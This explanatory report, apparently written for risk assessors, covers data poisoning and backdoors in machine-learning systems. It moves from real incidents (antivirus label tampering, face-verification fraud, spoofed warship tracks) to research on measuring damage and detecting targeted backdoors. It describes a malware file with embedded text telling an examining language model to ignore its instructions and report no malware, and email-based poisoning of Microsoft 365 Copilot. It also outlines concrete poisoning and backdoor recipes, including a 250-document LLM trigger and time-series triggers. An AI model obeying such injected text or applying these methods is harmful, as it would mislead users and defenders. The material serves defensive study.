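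There is good evidence that files were altered, that antivirus products gave wrong verdicts and that some customers were harmed. Only the identity of the culprit is a matter of allegation. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and Batchelder told his staff not to look for whoever did it. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Antivirus products of that period relied heavily on signatures and file similarity, so these attacks probably corrupted lists and matching rules as often as they corrupted a trained model, though they entered the product by the same route in either case.

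The dispute also showed how labels spread from one company to another. In 2010 Kaspersky had publicised an experiment in which VirusTotal was told that the company considered ten harmless files malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging them. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival Russian firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the antivirus products did. Sharov said it was unclear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous sources' claims.

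These tests matter to anyone who trains a model on antivirus verdicts, because a rule such as Suciu and colleagues' threshold of two engines is sensible only if the engines' verdicts are independent. If fourteen companies copy one verdict, a dataset can show fourteen votes from a single analysis. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and that false positives were much less of a problem than before. An assessor should check whether that is still true of the engines behind a particular dataset.

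### Wigs, cropped logos and a message to the machine

Attempts to fool a model that is already trained are easier to find. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim state unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, not any others that succeeded, and calculating a rate would require the total number of checks.

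The harm is proven in one man's case. MITRE reports that he filed at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. Vassilev and colleagues, citing federal prosecutors, put the scheme at $2.5 million. The man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The system failed by accepting the forged licences. The face matcher arguably made no mistake, since both pictures showed the same person. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

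In a second case in the catalogue, which began in 2018, two people in China used false camera images to get past the face recognition on a local government's tax system. They set up a shell company, sent invoices through the system and collected $77 million.

Attackers have targeted a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which are copies of real login pages built to steal passwords. The product scores a picture of each page with several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 pages that someone had altered to mislead the classifier, according to a summary of their study by Vassilev and colleagues. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

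MITRE adds that the attackers mainly altered brand logos. The altered pages evaded the one model that compares a page's appearance with a known brand, but other parts of the product still flagged them. There is no sign that a victim lost a password as a result of the attack.

The 100 pages are about 2.2% of the sample, but the true share of manipulated pages among all phishing pages could be higher or lower. The sample contained only pages that the product could not classify with confidence. Manipulated pages that it confidently passed as harmless or confidently blocked would not have reached an analyst.

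Some attackers now put text in malware to mislead the language models that examine it. In June 2025 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, described one such file, which someone in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained plain English text telling any language model that examined the file to disregard its instructions and report that it had found no malware. According to MITRE, this did not work on any of the models that Check Point tested. The malware was also unfinished, since it displayed the files it collected but did not send them anywhere. It was evidently a trial of the idea, and there is no evidence that it caused harm.

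Attackers can also deliver the same kind of text by email, because many organisations let an assistant read their staff's mail. The email attacks among the first 61 ATLAS cases are all exercises. In August 2024 researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated retrieval poisoning through a mailbox instead of the web. They sent a message containing false bank details to an account that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked the assistant for a supplier's account number, it gave the attackers' number. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an email nobody had opened could make the same assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

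### Phantom warships and propaganda sites

Conflict forecasting has an example of false data in ship tracking, although nobody has tied it to a wrong forecast. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions, and anyone with a receiver can collect the signals. On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres. SkyTruth's *Systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (2021) reports that the Swedish Navy told a newspaper the positions were false.

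Bjorn Bergman, an analyst with the non-profit groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found an unusual pattern in the false messages and searched the archive for it. The same pattern appeared in parts of the tracks of nearly a hundred US and European naval vessels. He confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries, according to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*. The rest are suspected cases that matched the pattern but were not confirmed.

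Some of the false tracks placed warships in disputed waters or near other countries' naval bases. In an NPR interview carried by KENW (2021), Bergman said the tracks mainly put US and European ships in the waters around Russian-occupied Crimea, and that someone had tried to make them plausible. Engadget reported that the false signals all came through receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. Analysts thought the data pointed to a single perpetrator, possibly Russia, but could not be certain.

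No confrontation followed, and none of these accounts describes a prediction system that used the false tracks. But a forecasting system that counts warships near a disputed coast would have received false input that day. If its developers had kept the records for training, it would later have learned that a foreign fleet can gather off Crimea without consequences. Comparing shore signals with satellite signals exposed the false tracks, but a system that received only shore signals could not have made that comparison.

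The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages, attempts something similar with text. Several researchers suspect that it is really aimed at chatbots that learn from the web or search it. Testers have found chatbots repeating claims that the network carried, but the chatbots may have got them elsewhere, because the sites copy much of their material from Russian state media and social-media channels. To attribute an answer to the network, a tester would need to see that the chatbot retrieved one of the network's pages and that the answer changes when that page is removed.

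### Break-ins at the places that host models

An attacker who wants to reach many organisations at once might target a site from which they all download models and datasets. The best-known such site is Hugging Face. In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs, a security company, reported that some models on Hugging Face contained malware that the site's scanner had missed. Loading one of these models gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

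The attackers in that case used a model file to carry ordinary malware, without needing to corrupt the model's predictions. Intruders made a similar choice in a longer campaign against Ray, a program for running machine-learning work on many computers at once. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that attackers had been breaking into poorly protected Ray installations for at least seven months, and they found cryptocurrency-mining software there. The installations also exposed passwords and keys, including Hugging Face credentials that could have let the intruders replace an organisation's models with altered ones.

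Reports that a system was exposed to attack can be mistaken for reports that it was attacked. Trend Micro, a security vendor, found more than 8,000 private stores of software packages open to the internet, containing more than 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders write to them. Trend Micro describes its case study as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists the same case as an exercise by the company's own researchers. In 2020 an outside researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, and found keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE counts this as an incident, though it describes only what a malicious visitor could have done to the model.

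None of the 18 incidents involves an attacker altering a hosted model or dataset to cause wrong predictions. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the possibility of such tampering on a larger scale, because anyone with write access to such a site could change a file after its publisher uploaded it. The breach alone does not show that anyone did so. An agency that downloaded models or data from the site around that time should compare its copies with hashes recorded before the breach and kept elsewhere.

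### Rare, or rarely noticed

This short record may mean that poisoning is rare because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Vassilev and colleagues lean towards this view when they call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the study by Apruzzese and colleagues that contains the phishing case, expresses a related view in its title. (A gradient is a calculation that attackers can use to find which small change to an input will most affect a model.) A criminal who can quickly blur a logo has little reason to spend months preparing training examples that may never be used.

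The intrusions at the Ray installations are probably the best evidence for this side. The intruders had access that would have let them tamper with models, but the traces they left came from cryptocurrency mining. The people who put malware into model files on Hugging Face likewise sought direct control of a computer. But both groups look like ordinary criminals after quick returns. A government that wants to keep one district's forecast low next spring has different aims, so the behavior of these groups is weak evidence of what it would do.

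The other reading is that poisoning happens and nobody notices. Its supporters can point out that each known attack was either conspicuous or easy for its victim to check. Customers rang Microsoft because their printers had stopped working, McAfee's researchers saw a surge of near-identical files, and the Gmail attackers sent huge numbers of reports. The Swedish Navy knew where its own ships were. A targeted attack on a malware detector is neither conspicuous nor easy to check, because if a poisoned model lets one gang's program through, customers see no alarm and have no reason to complain.

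Two of the investigations also suggest that the first discovery is often a small part of the whole. Batchelder's team started with one printer file and ended with thousands of altered files. Bergman started with nine ships and found nearly a hundred with the same pattern. In both cases, the rest were already in the data before anyone searched for them. This is evidence of undercounting, but only for attacks that leave a common pattern. It can't establish that less conspicuous attacks exist, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of one such method, buying expired domains.

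None of these accounts shows how often attacks occur. The ID.me number has no total to compare it with, the phishing sample is unrepresentative, and MITRE collects only cases that people choose to submit or publish. To calculate how often poisoning occurs, someone would have to examine the training data of many working systems, using a method known to find poisoned examples, and report how many systems were affected. Vendors that ran such a search would have a commercial reason not to publish the results.

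An assessor can still rank sources of data by how likely an attack is. Vassilev and colleagues observe that Tay, the Gmail filter and the VirusTotal classifiers all kept learning from new material that outsiders supplied. Attempts seem to be routine when a system learns this way and an attacker can profit. Bursztein saw them regularly, and AVG received about four waves a year. The customs agency should therefore expect false recordings on its sharing platform eventually, and might raise that row from medium to high priority if the platform doesn't limit what one submitter can contribute. The record gives almost no guidance on the vendor's starting model. The ATLAS incidents include no backdoor in a supplier's threat detector, but a model with a backdoor that nobody has triggered would look the same from the outside as a model without one.

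## Measuring how much poisoned training data lowers accuracy

Public accounts of poisoning incidents do not record how far any model's accuracy fell. To find out how an attack would affect a particular system, an assessor has to poison a copy of it and measure the result. This produces a damage curve, which plots the model's errors against the share of its training data that is false.

### Drawing a damage curve

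The assessor starts with a test set whose labels she can trust. For the customs agency, this might be several thousand connections that two analysts have checked by hand and that nobody with write access to the training data can change. She uses the same set throughout so that any change in the scores comes from the model.

The test set needs enough real threats to measure small drops in recall. If it contains 100 and the model catches 90% of them, chance alone typically shifts the measured recall by about three percentage points, so the curve cannot reliably show a two-point loss. With 1,000 threats, the typical error is about one point. Getting that many will probably require making threats far more common in the test set than they are on the network, then recalculating precision for the real base rate.

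She then copies the training data, replaces a small share of the copy with poison, retrains the model exactly as the agency does, and scores it on the test set. She repeats this at rising shares, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and runs each several times with different random choices. The lower shares matter most. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that researchers have rarely considered rates above 20%, because an attacker can realistically control only a small fraction of a network's packets.

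The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, or p / (n + p) for n clean examples and p poisoned ones. Adding 25 false records to 100 clean ones gives a rate of 20%. Dividing by the clean records alone would give 25%, so two curves of accuracy against poisoning rate are comparable only if both use the same formula.

The assessor plots recall, the false-positive rate and calibration separately, because poisoned data can severely damage one without affecting the others. When she checks calibration, she has to reweight the test cases to match the real base rate of threats, or a well-calibrated model will look badly calibrated.

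The evaluator reads the finished accuracy curve alongside the threat model. If no single outsider can supply more than 2% of the training examples, the accuracy lost at 2% poisoning matters much more than a collapse at 15%.

### Random errors and chosen ones

The easiest poison to make is random label flipping, and many published curves rest on it. It is a poor stand-in for an attacker, for a reason that a little algebra makes plain. Suppose someone flips a fraction ε of the labels at random, and the model has enough data to learn the resulting probabilities exactly. A case whose true probability of being a threat is p now gets

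p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, a higher p gives a higher p′, and a case above 0.5 stays above it, so the model ranks cases as well as before and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not change. Real models do lose accuracy under random flipping, but only because their data are limited and they fit some of the errors.

Flipping even a few labels worsens a model's calibration. With 10% of the labels flipped, a software flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation gets a predicted probability of 10.8%, and no flaw gets less than 10%. An organisation that fixes every flaw with a predicted probability of 10% or more would then have to fix all of them, although a test of accuracy at a 50% threshold would not reveal the problem.

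An informed attacker can choose which labels to flip. Of the 1,000,000 events the detector examined each day, 100 were real threats. An attacker who can flip 100 labels, or 0.01% of one day's data, can mark every threat as harmless. Flipping 100 labels at random would have only about a 1% chance of hitting even one threat.

*Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of flipping labels in KDDCUP'99, an old public dataset of network connections. One test flipped 20% of the labels at random. The other flipped the labels of connections close to the model's decision boundary, the line that separates connections classified as normal from those classified as attacks. The table gives each model's accuracy.

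| Model | No poison | Random flips | Flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% |
| Support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| Boosted trees, the method behind EPSS | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

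Butt and colleagues write that flipping labels at random made every model worse, but their figures show three of the four improving slightly. Flipping chosen labels ruined two models. The support vector machine classified every connection as an attack, which gave it perfect recall. Logistic regression came close to doing the same. Its recall rose from 82% to 95%, which would look like an improvement if plotted alone, but its false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 9% to about 99%.

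The comparison is not quite fair, because the first attack was defined by a percentage and the second by a distance threshold, so they may have changed different numbers of labels. The trees' resistance to the second attack is also little evidence of how they would perform against poisoned data designed to target trees.

### A spam filter worked by hand

Spam filters show how an attacker can do better than chance without falsifying any labels. SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, gives every word a score. Write a for the share of spam messages that contain the word and h for the share of legitimate messages that do. The word's raw spam score is

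a / (a + h).

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and "invoice" occurs in 200 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Then h is 4%, a is 0.04%, and the score is 0.04 / 4.04, or about 1%, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate.

An attacker now sends 100 spam messages that contain "invoice", about 1% of all the mail. The filter correctly learns them as spam. The word then occurs in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, so a is 2%, and the score is 2 / (2 + 4), or about 33%. The word is still evidence that a message is legitimate, but much weaker evidence than before.

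The scores of rare words change more. If a supplier's name occurs in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, the same 100 messages raise its raw score from zero to about 95%, so a name that only real correspondents used becomes evidence of spam. (SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, but this correction has little effect once a word has appeared in a hundred messages.) The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a message. By default, it files the message as legitimate if the result is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

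In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested an attack that puts a whole word list in each email, so that 100 messages can shift a spam filter's scores for tens of thousands of words. They drew a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the emails of the energy company Enron. They then added attack messages containing either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less harm because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real messages.

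The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker had to supply. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a defender would notice it more easily by counting words than by counting messages. An assessor should therefore report the poison's share in more than one unit, such as messages and words.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes a similar experiment from 2004, which predates the earliest attacks in the NIST taxonomy. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and found that a filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They added the words to both the training and test messages, so their figures do not isolate the effect of poisoning.

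Programs that generate signatures for computer worms had the same weakness. One of them, Polygraph, took traffic that another system had marked as suspicious and extracted the patterns that a worm's copies had in common. It was designed to tolerate some harmless traffic marked by mistake. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that an attacker could still keep it from producing an accurate signature by crafting harmless traffic that would be marked as suspicious.

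Nelson and colleagues describe an attack from the same period on another signature generator, Autograph. The attacker first makes a machine misbehave so that Autograph marks it as suspicious, then uses it to send traffic that resembles ordinary use. Autograph writes rules to block that traffic, and those rules also block legitimate users. In both attacks, the false examples were few or easy to produce, and the harm came from their content.

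### The attacker's optimisation problem

A spam filter's scores are simple enough for an attacker to see which words to add. For other models he can let a computer search for the most damaging examples. Jagielski and colleagues write the search as two problems, one inside the other:

maximise W(D, θ*) over the choice of poison P,

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ).

T is the clean training data and P is the attacker's examples. In the second line, the defender trains as usual, choosing the parameters θ that minimise the training loss L, a measure of error, on the clean and poisoned data together, without knowing which is which. In the first line, the attacker chooses P to maximise the trained model's loss W on unseen clean data D. This is a bilevel optimisation problem. If the attacker computes W only on the few cases he cares about, the same formula describes a targeted attack,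 which can leave overall accuracy intact.

The inner problem makes the search slow, because the attacker must retrain the model to see what each change to P does. If he has 100 false examples and adjusts each of them 50 times, he has to train the model 5,000 times. At one hour per run, the search takes about 208 days.

For simple models, an attacker can calculate how a slight change to one false example would shift the trained parameters, without retraining the model first. The slope of the training loss is zero once training has finished, and requiring it to stay zero as the example changes gives an equation for the shift. The attacker can then move the example in the direction that increases the model's error most before retraining. Neural networks have no such exact equation, so attackers have to approximate.

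Even with the shortcut, the search usually stops at the most damaging poison near its starting point, and more damaging poison may exist elsewhere. An assessor who runs such an attack therefore learns only a lower bound on the damage that an attacker of that kind could do.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this approach to attack classifiers of handwritten digits. Each model learned to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from only 100 images. The search started with a mislabelled image and changed its pixels step by step. In the runs they showed, adding a single finished image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image did much less harm before the search altered it, and the difference is the harm that random label flipping misses. The finished images looked like a blend of both digits, with the foot of the 7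 straightened to resemble a 1. Adding more of these images kept raising the error, though it varied a lot from run to run.

Jagielski and colleagues extended the method to models that predict a number, a task closer to forecasting deaths in a conflict than to sorting files. They took 1,400 records from each of three datasets, which covered house prices, loan interest rates and patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training data and averaged the results over five runs. The worst attack multiplied the model's mean squared error by 155.7. Poisoning 20% of the training data changed the warfarin dose recommended by one type of model by at least 139% for half the patients. Poisoning 8% still changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients.

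The house-price results show how much a damage curve depends on the attack used. All prices were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. These are the errors that one common model made under an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers and under the best attack that Jagielski and colleagues found.

| Mean squared error on house prices | 12% poisoned | 16% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
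| Adapted attack | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Best attack | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

At 20%, the best attack did nearly seven times as much damage. The damage had already levelled off at 12%, so an assessor would have to test lower rates to see where it began. An error of 0.369 is also worse than a constant guess, since a model that answered 0.5 for every house could never score above 0.25. On the loan data, the same comparison gave only 0.027 and 0.038 at 20%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a straight-line model fitted the loan data badly even before poisoning, so the attack had less accuracy to remove. Likewise, the factor of 155.7 is so large partly because the starting error was very small.

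### Surrogate models

An outside attacker seldom has the defender's training data, so he runs the search against a substitute model of the kind Suciu and colleagues describe, then submits the poison to the real system. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with two attacks on two types of model for each of their three datasets. In ten of the twelve cases, the error from poison made with substitute data was between 0.89 and 1.30 times the error from poison made with the real data. In the other two cases, both on house prices, the ratios were 0.48 and 1.78.

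Keeping the training data secret therefore did little to protect these models. However, the attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm, and Suciu and colleagues had found that hiding features could defeat an evasion attack almost completely.

Jagielski and colleagues also built a much faster attack, which needs only the averages of the data, how the features vary together, and the ability to query the model. On the house-price data, it took about a tenth of a second, while the full search took between five and seven minutes. The faster attack was usually weaker than the full search, but in one case it did 11% more damage.

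Assessors can also use surrogates. The customs agency could run the compute-intensive search against a small, fast copy of its detector, then put the resulting poison into the real training process and retrain once for each point on the curve. The result would still be a lower limit on the possible damage, but a looser one than a search against the real detector would give, because some of the poison that works on the copy would not work on the real detector.

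### Two studies from 2026

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, give the clearest recent set of poisoning rates. They trained three kinds of model on 8,000 small images from each of two collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with random wrong labels on 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on 2,000 clean images.

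| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Digits | Support vector machine | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Clothing | Support vector machine | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
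| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The forest's accuracy hardly changed, and on clothing images it seemed to rise with more poison. The rise is probably noise, since Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed, and on 2,000 images chance alone can shift accuracy by half a percentage point or more.

The forest's accuracy held steady in large part because of the test's design. Each dataset has ten classes, so when 20% of the labels are wrong at random, 80% of the images of a given digit still carry the right label, and each wrong label gets only about 2%. Averaging many trees then easily recovers the right label. Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that forests resist poisoning in general, and the same forests readily learned a backdoor.

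Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied models trained on traffic from Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and factory sensors. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on three public collections of this traffic, each with more than a million records. They then retrained the models on data poisoned in four ways: flipped labels, extreme values, artificial outliers, and malicious records altered to resemble harmless ones.

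Flipped labels did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 40% in severe cases. The two tree-based models lost less accuracy than logistic regression and the neural network. Artificial outliers had mild effects. Disguised malicious records sharply lowered the accuracy of logistic regression and the neural network on the CICIoT2023 dataset but made little difference on the other two datasets.

Wulnye and colleagues do not state what share of the data they poisoned, so readers cannot relate the loss in accuracy to the amount of poison. A 40% loss would be alarming from 1% poison but expected from 45%. They present the poisoned scores only as charts, without exact losses for each model, and do not make clear whether 40% means percentage points. They do find that tree-based models lose less accuracy than linear ones under crude attacks. Khan and Abusaqer found the same, as did Butt and colleagues.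 An agency choosing between two otherwise equal detectors could reasonably give this some weight.

### From laboratory data to a working detector

Most laboratory datasets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real network traffic does. In the test data used by Butt and colleagues, 57% of the connections were attacks. Their logistic regression had a false-positive rate of about 9% before any poisoning. On a network with 1,000,000 events a day and 100 real threats, it would raise more than 90,000 false alarms daily. That is too many for practical use, so the accuracy this detector loses under poisoning is a weak guide to how much a detector in actual use by an agency would lose.

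High accuracy on these datasets can also hide weaknesses. Wulnye and colleagues trained a random forest that was 99.3% accurate on clean CICIoT2023 data, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 74%. It must already have been classifying some kinds of attack poorly, and doing slightly worse on a rare kind would barely change its accuracy.

Several experiments gave the attacker more power than an outsider would have. In Biggio and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could set every pixel of an image, and in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, every value in a record. Someone who uploads malware has to keep the program working and usually can't choose its label. The label-flipping studies assume the attacker has access to the labels, so in the customs agency's threat model their results apply to attacks on the analysts' verdicts, not to attacks through the sharing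 platform.

Other features of the experiments make the damage look too small. The 2026 studies used crude attacks without optimizing them. Every experiment also poisoned the data once and retrained the detector once, but if a detector is retrained monthly, an attacker can add more poisoned data each month. Wulnye and colleagues call for large-scale attack simulations on live networks, which would resolve some of this uncertainty. Until then, the agency's best evidence would come from its own data and training process.

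The largest gap is calibration, which none of these classifier studies measured, although flipping labels at random distorts predicted probabilities long before it changes many classifications. An office that acts on a forecast of 10% has to measure for itself how calibration changes as the share of poisoned data grows.

Poisoning a given percentage of the data is also harder when the dataset is large. One image among 101 is about 1% of the data, and one person could supply it. For a commercial malware classifier, 1% would mean hundreds of thousands of files or more, and the vendor would have to select all of them for training.

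## Testing for targeted failures and hidden triggers

A damage curve plots a model's average errors, so it hardly changes when an attacker aims to cause only a few specific errors. Suppose the customs agency tests its detector on 1,000 malicious connections and the detector catches 900. Three of those 900 come from a tool that one smuggling ring uses. If poisoned data makes the detector miss those three, measured recall falls from 90% to 89.7%, which is well within the variation of about one percentage point that chance alone can cause.

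A backdoor may not change the test score, because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. If a trigger combines eight independent feature values, each present in a tenth of ordinary files, only about one ordinary file in 100 million would have all eight by chance. A bigger test set of ordinary files would not help, so an assessor who does not know the attacker's cases needs tests that can find them.

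### Errors on one case or one group

The misleading tweets, doctored blacklists and harmless apps with borrowed features that Suciu and colleagues describe are all versions of one targeted attack, which they call StingRay. In each, the attacker finds training examples that already have the label he wants for his target, copies some of the target's features into them, and checks on his substitute model that the target's prediction has changed but most others have not. StingRay worked against four prediction systems built on three learning algorithms, and it got past two existing defences.

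The assessor can't test every target, but she can list the cases an adversary would most like to hide, such as the ring's tool or a particular border district. She needs many trusted examples of each. If the test set held 50 variants of the tool instead of three, a drop in detections from 45 to 10 would be obvious.

Some attackers want the model to make errors on a whole group of similar cases. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2021) called this a subpopulation attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker defines the group by shared feature values, or finds it with a clustering program, and adds wrongly labelled examples from the group to the training data. The trained model then misjudges members of the group that the attacker has not altered, so the attack needs no trigger. On a network, the group might be all encrypted connections from one port at night.

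The natural test for targeted failures is to measure the error rate separately for each group. If a group makes up 2% of cases and its error rate rises from 10% to 60%, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, but the attack is obvious from the group's own error rate. Choosing the groups is difficult. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 possible subgroups, since each attribute can be yes, no or ignored. Most of these subgroups would contain too few test cases to measure, and an assessor who checks 1,000 unaffected groups at a 1% significance level should expect about ten to look suspicious by chance.

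Many errors in one group don't prove that the training data was poisoned. Wulnye and colleagues' forest evidently did badly on some kinds of attack even without poisoning. The assessor learns more by comparing a group's errors before and after retraining, or by retraining without one source of data to see whether the errors disappear.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues chose the triggers for their clean-label backdoors using software meant to explain a classifier's decisions. The software estimates how far each feature value pushes a decision towards "malicious" or "harmless". The attacker picks values that suit his purpose and that he can add to a file. The researchers demonstrated the attack on classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. In some tests they changed only features that they could alter without breaking the malware. They concluded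 that the stealthier versions were hard to defend against completely.

These backdoors had a weakness because their trigger worked for anyone's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a detector called MNTD could still recognise models with such backdoors. MNTD is a model trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs, using many small models of both kinds that were trained as examples.

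Because a malware author has no reason to protect anyone else's malware, Yang and colleagues designed a trigger that works only in combination with patterns already present in the malware author's own family of programs. The trigger has little effect in other groups' malware, so the backdoor leaves less for a detector to find. Their attack on an Android classifier evaded the leading defences they tried, including MNTD. They also built triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps, which shows that the attack does not depend on feature combinations that no real program could have.

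An assessor who inserts a suspected trigger into a random sample of malware and counts how many files get through could miss such a backdoor completely. She would have to repeat the test for each important malware family.

### When 250 documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, for some backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers were from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

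Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random words. A hundred documents did not work reliably. With 250, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

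A likely reason is that nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learned from the poisoned examples. When an attacker flips the label on an ordinary network connection, thousands of similar connections still carry the right label. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so extra clean text does little to weaken its effect. The same might be true of a rare combination of features in malware, but the study did not test malware classifiers.

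The study tested a narrow behaviour, the production of gibberish, which is easy to measure but useless to someone who wants a false forecast, because the user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Neither experiment shows that 250 documents could make a model lower its probability for one border clash while it answers every other question normally. An assessor should conclude that a model can be unsafe even when only a tiny percentage of its training data is poisoned, but not that 250 documents are enough for every purpose.

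### Backdoors in numerical forecasts

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, which has no labels to flip, by training it to predict a certain future whenever a certain pattern appears in past readings. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such backdoor for models that forecast many related series together, such as traffic at hundreds of road sensors.

1. The attacker trains his own forecaster on the clean data and finds the moments that it predicts worst, because these proved the easiest to poison.
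2. At each of these moments he overwrites the last four readings with a trigger and the next seven with the pattern he wants the model to forecast.
3. The victim trains a model on the altered series, and the model learns that the pattern follows the trigger.
4. Later, the attacker puts the trigger into live readings, and the model forecasts his pattern.

A small neural network shapes each trigger to fit the readings just before it, within a limit on the trigger's size. Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time points in 30% of the series. The 3% figure understates the tampering because each chosen point affects 11 readings. Up to about 10% of all values could have changed, or fewer if the altered stretches overlapped.

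*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from forecasts of 12 steps to as many as 720. The attacker trains the model, as a contractor might, and splits the trigger across two series. These are usually the series the attacker wants to control and another that tends to move before it, as temperature moves before electricity demand. An analyst who examines only the targeted series would see only part of the trigger. The attacker poisons 10% of the training examples by default, but the attack still worked at 1%.

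The table gives mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The last two columns give the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a low figure there means the attack succeeded. For the clean model, those two columns use inputs without a trigger.

| Attack and data | Ordinary error, clean model | Ordinary error, poisoned model | Gap from attacker's pattern, clean model | Gap from attacker's pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
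|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, road traffic | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| BackTime, weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| BackTime, electricity transformers | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |
| BadTime, electricity transformers, 96 steps | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.336 |
| BadTime, electricity transformers, 720 steps | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.505 |

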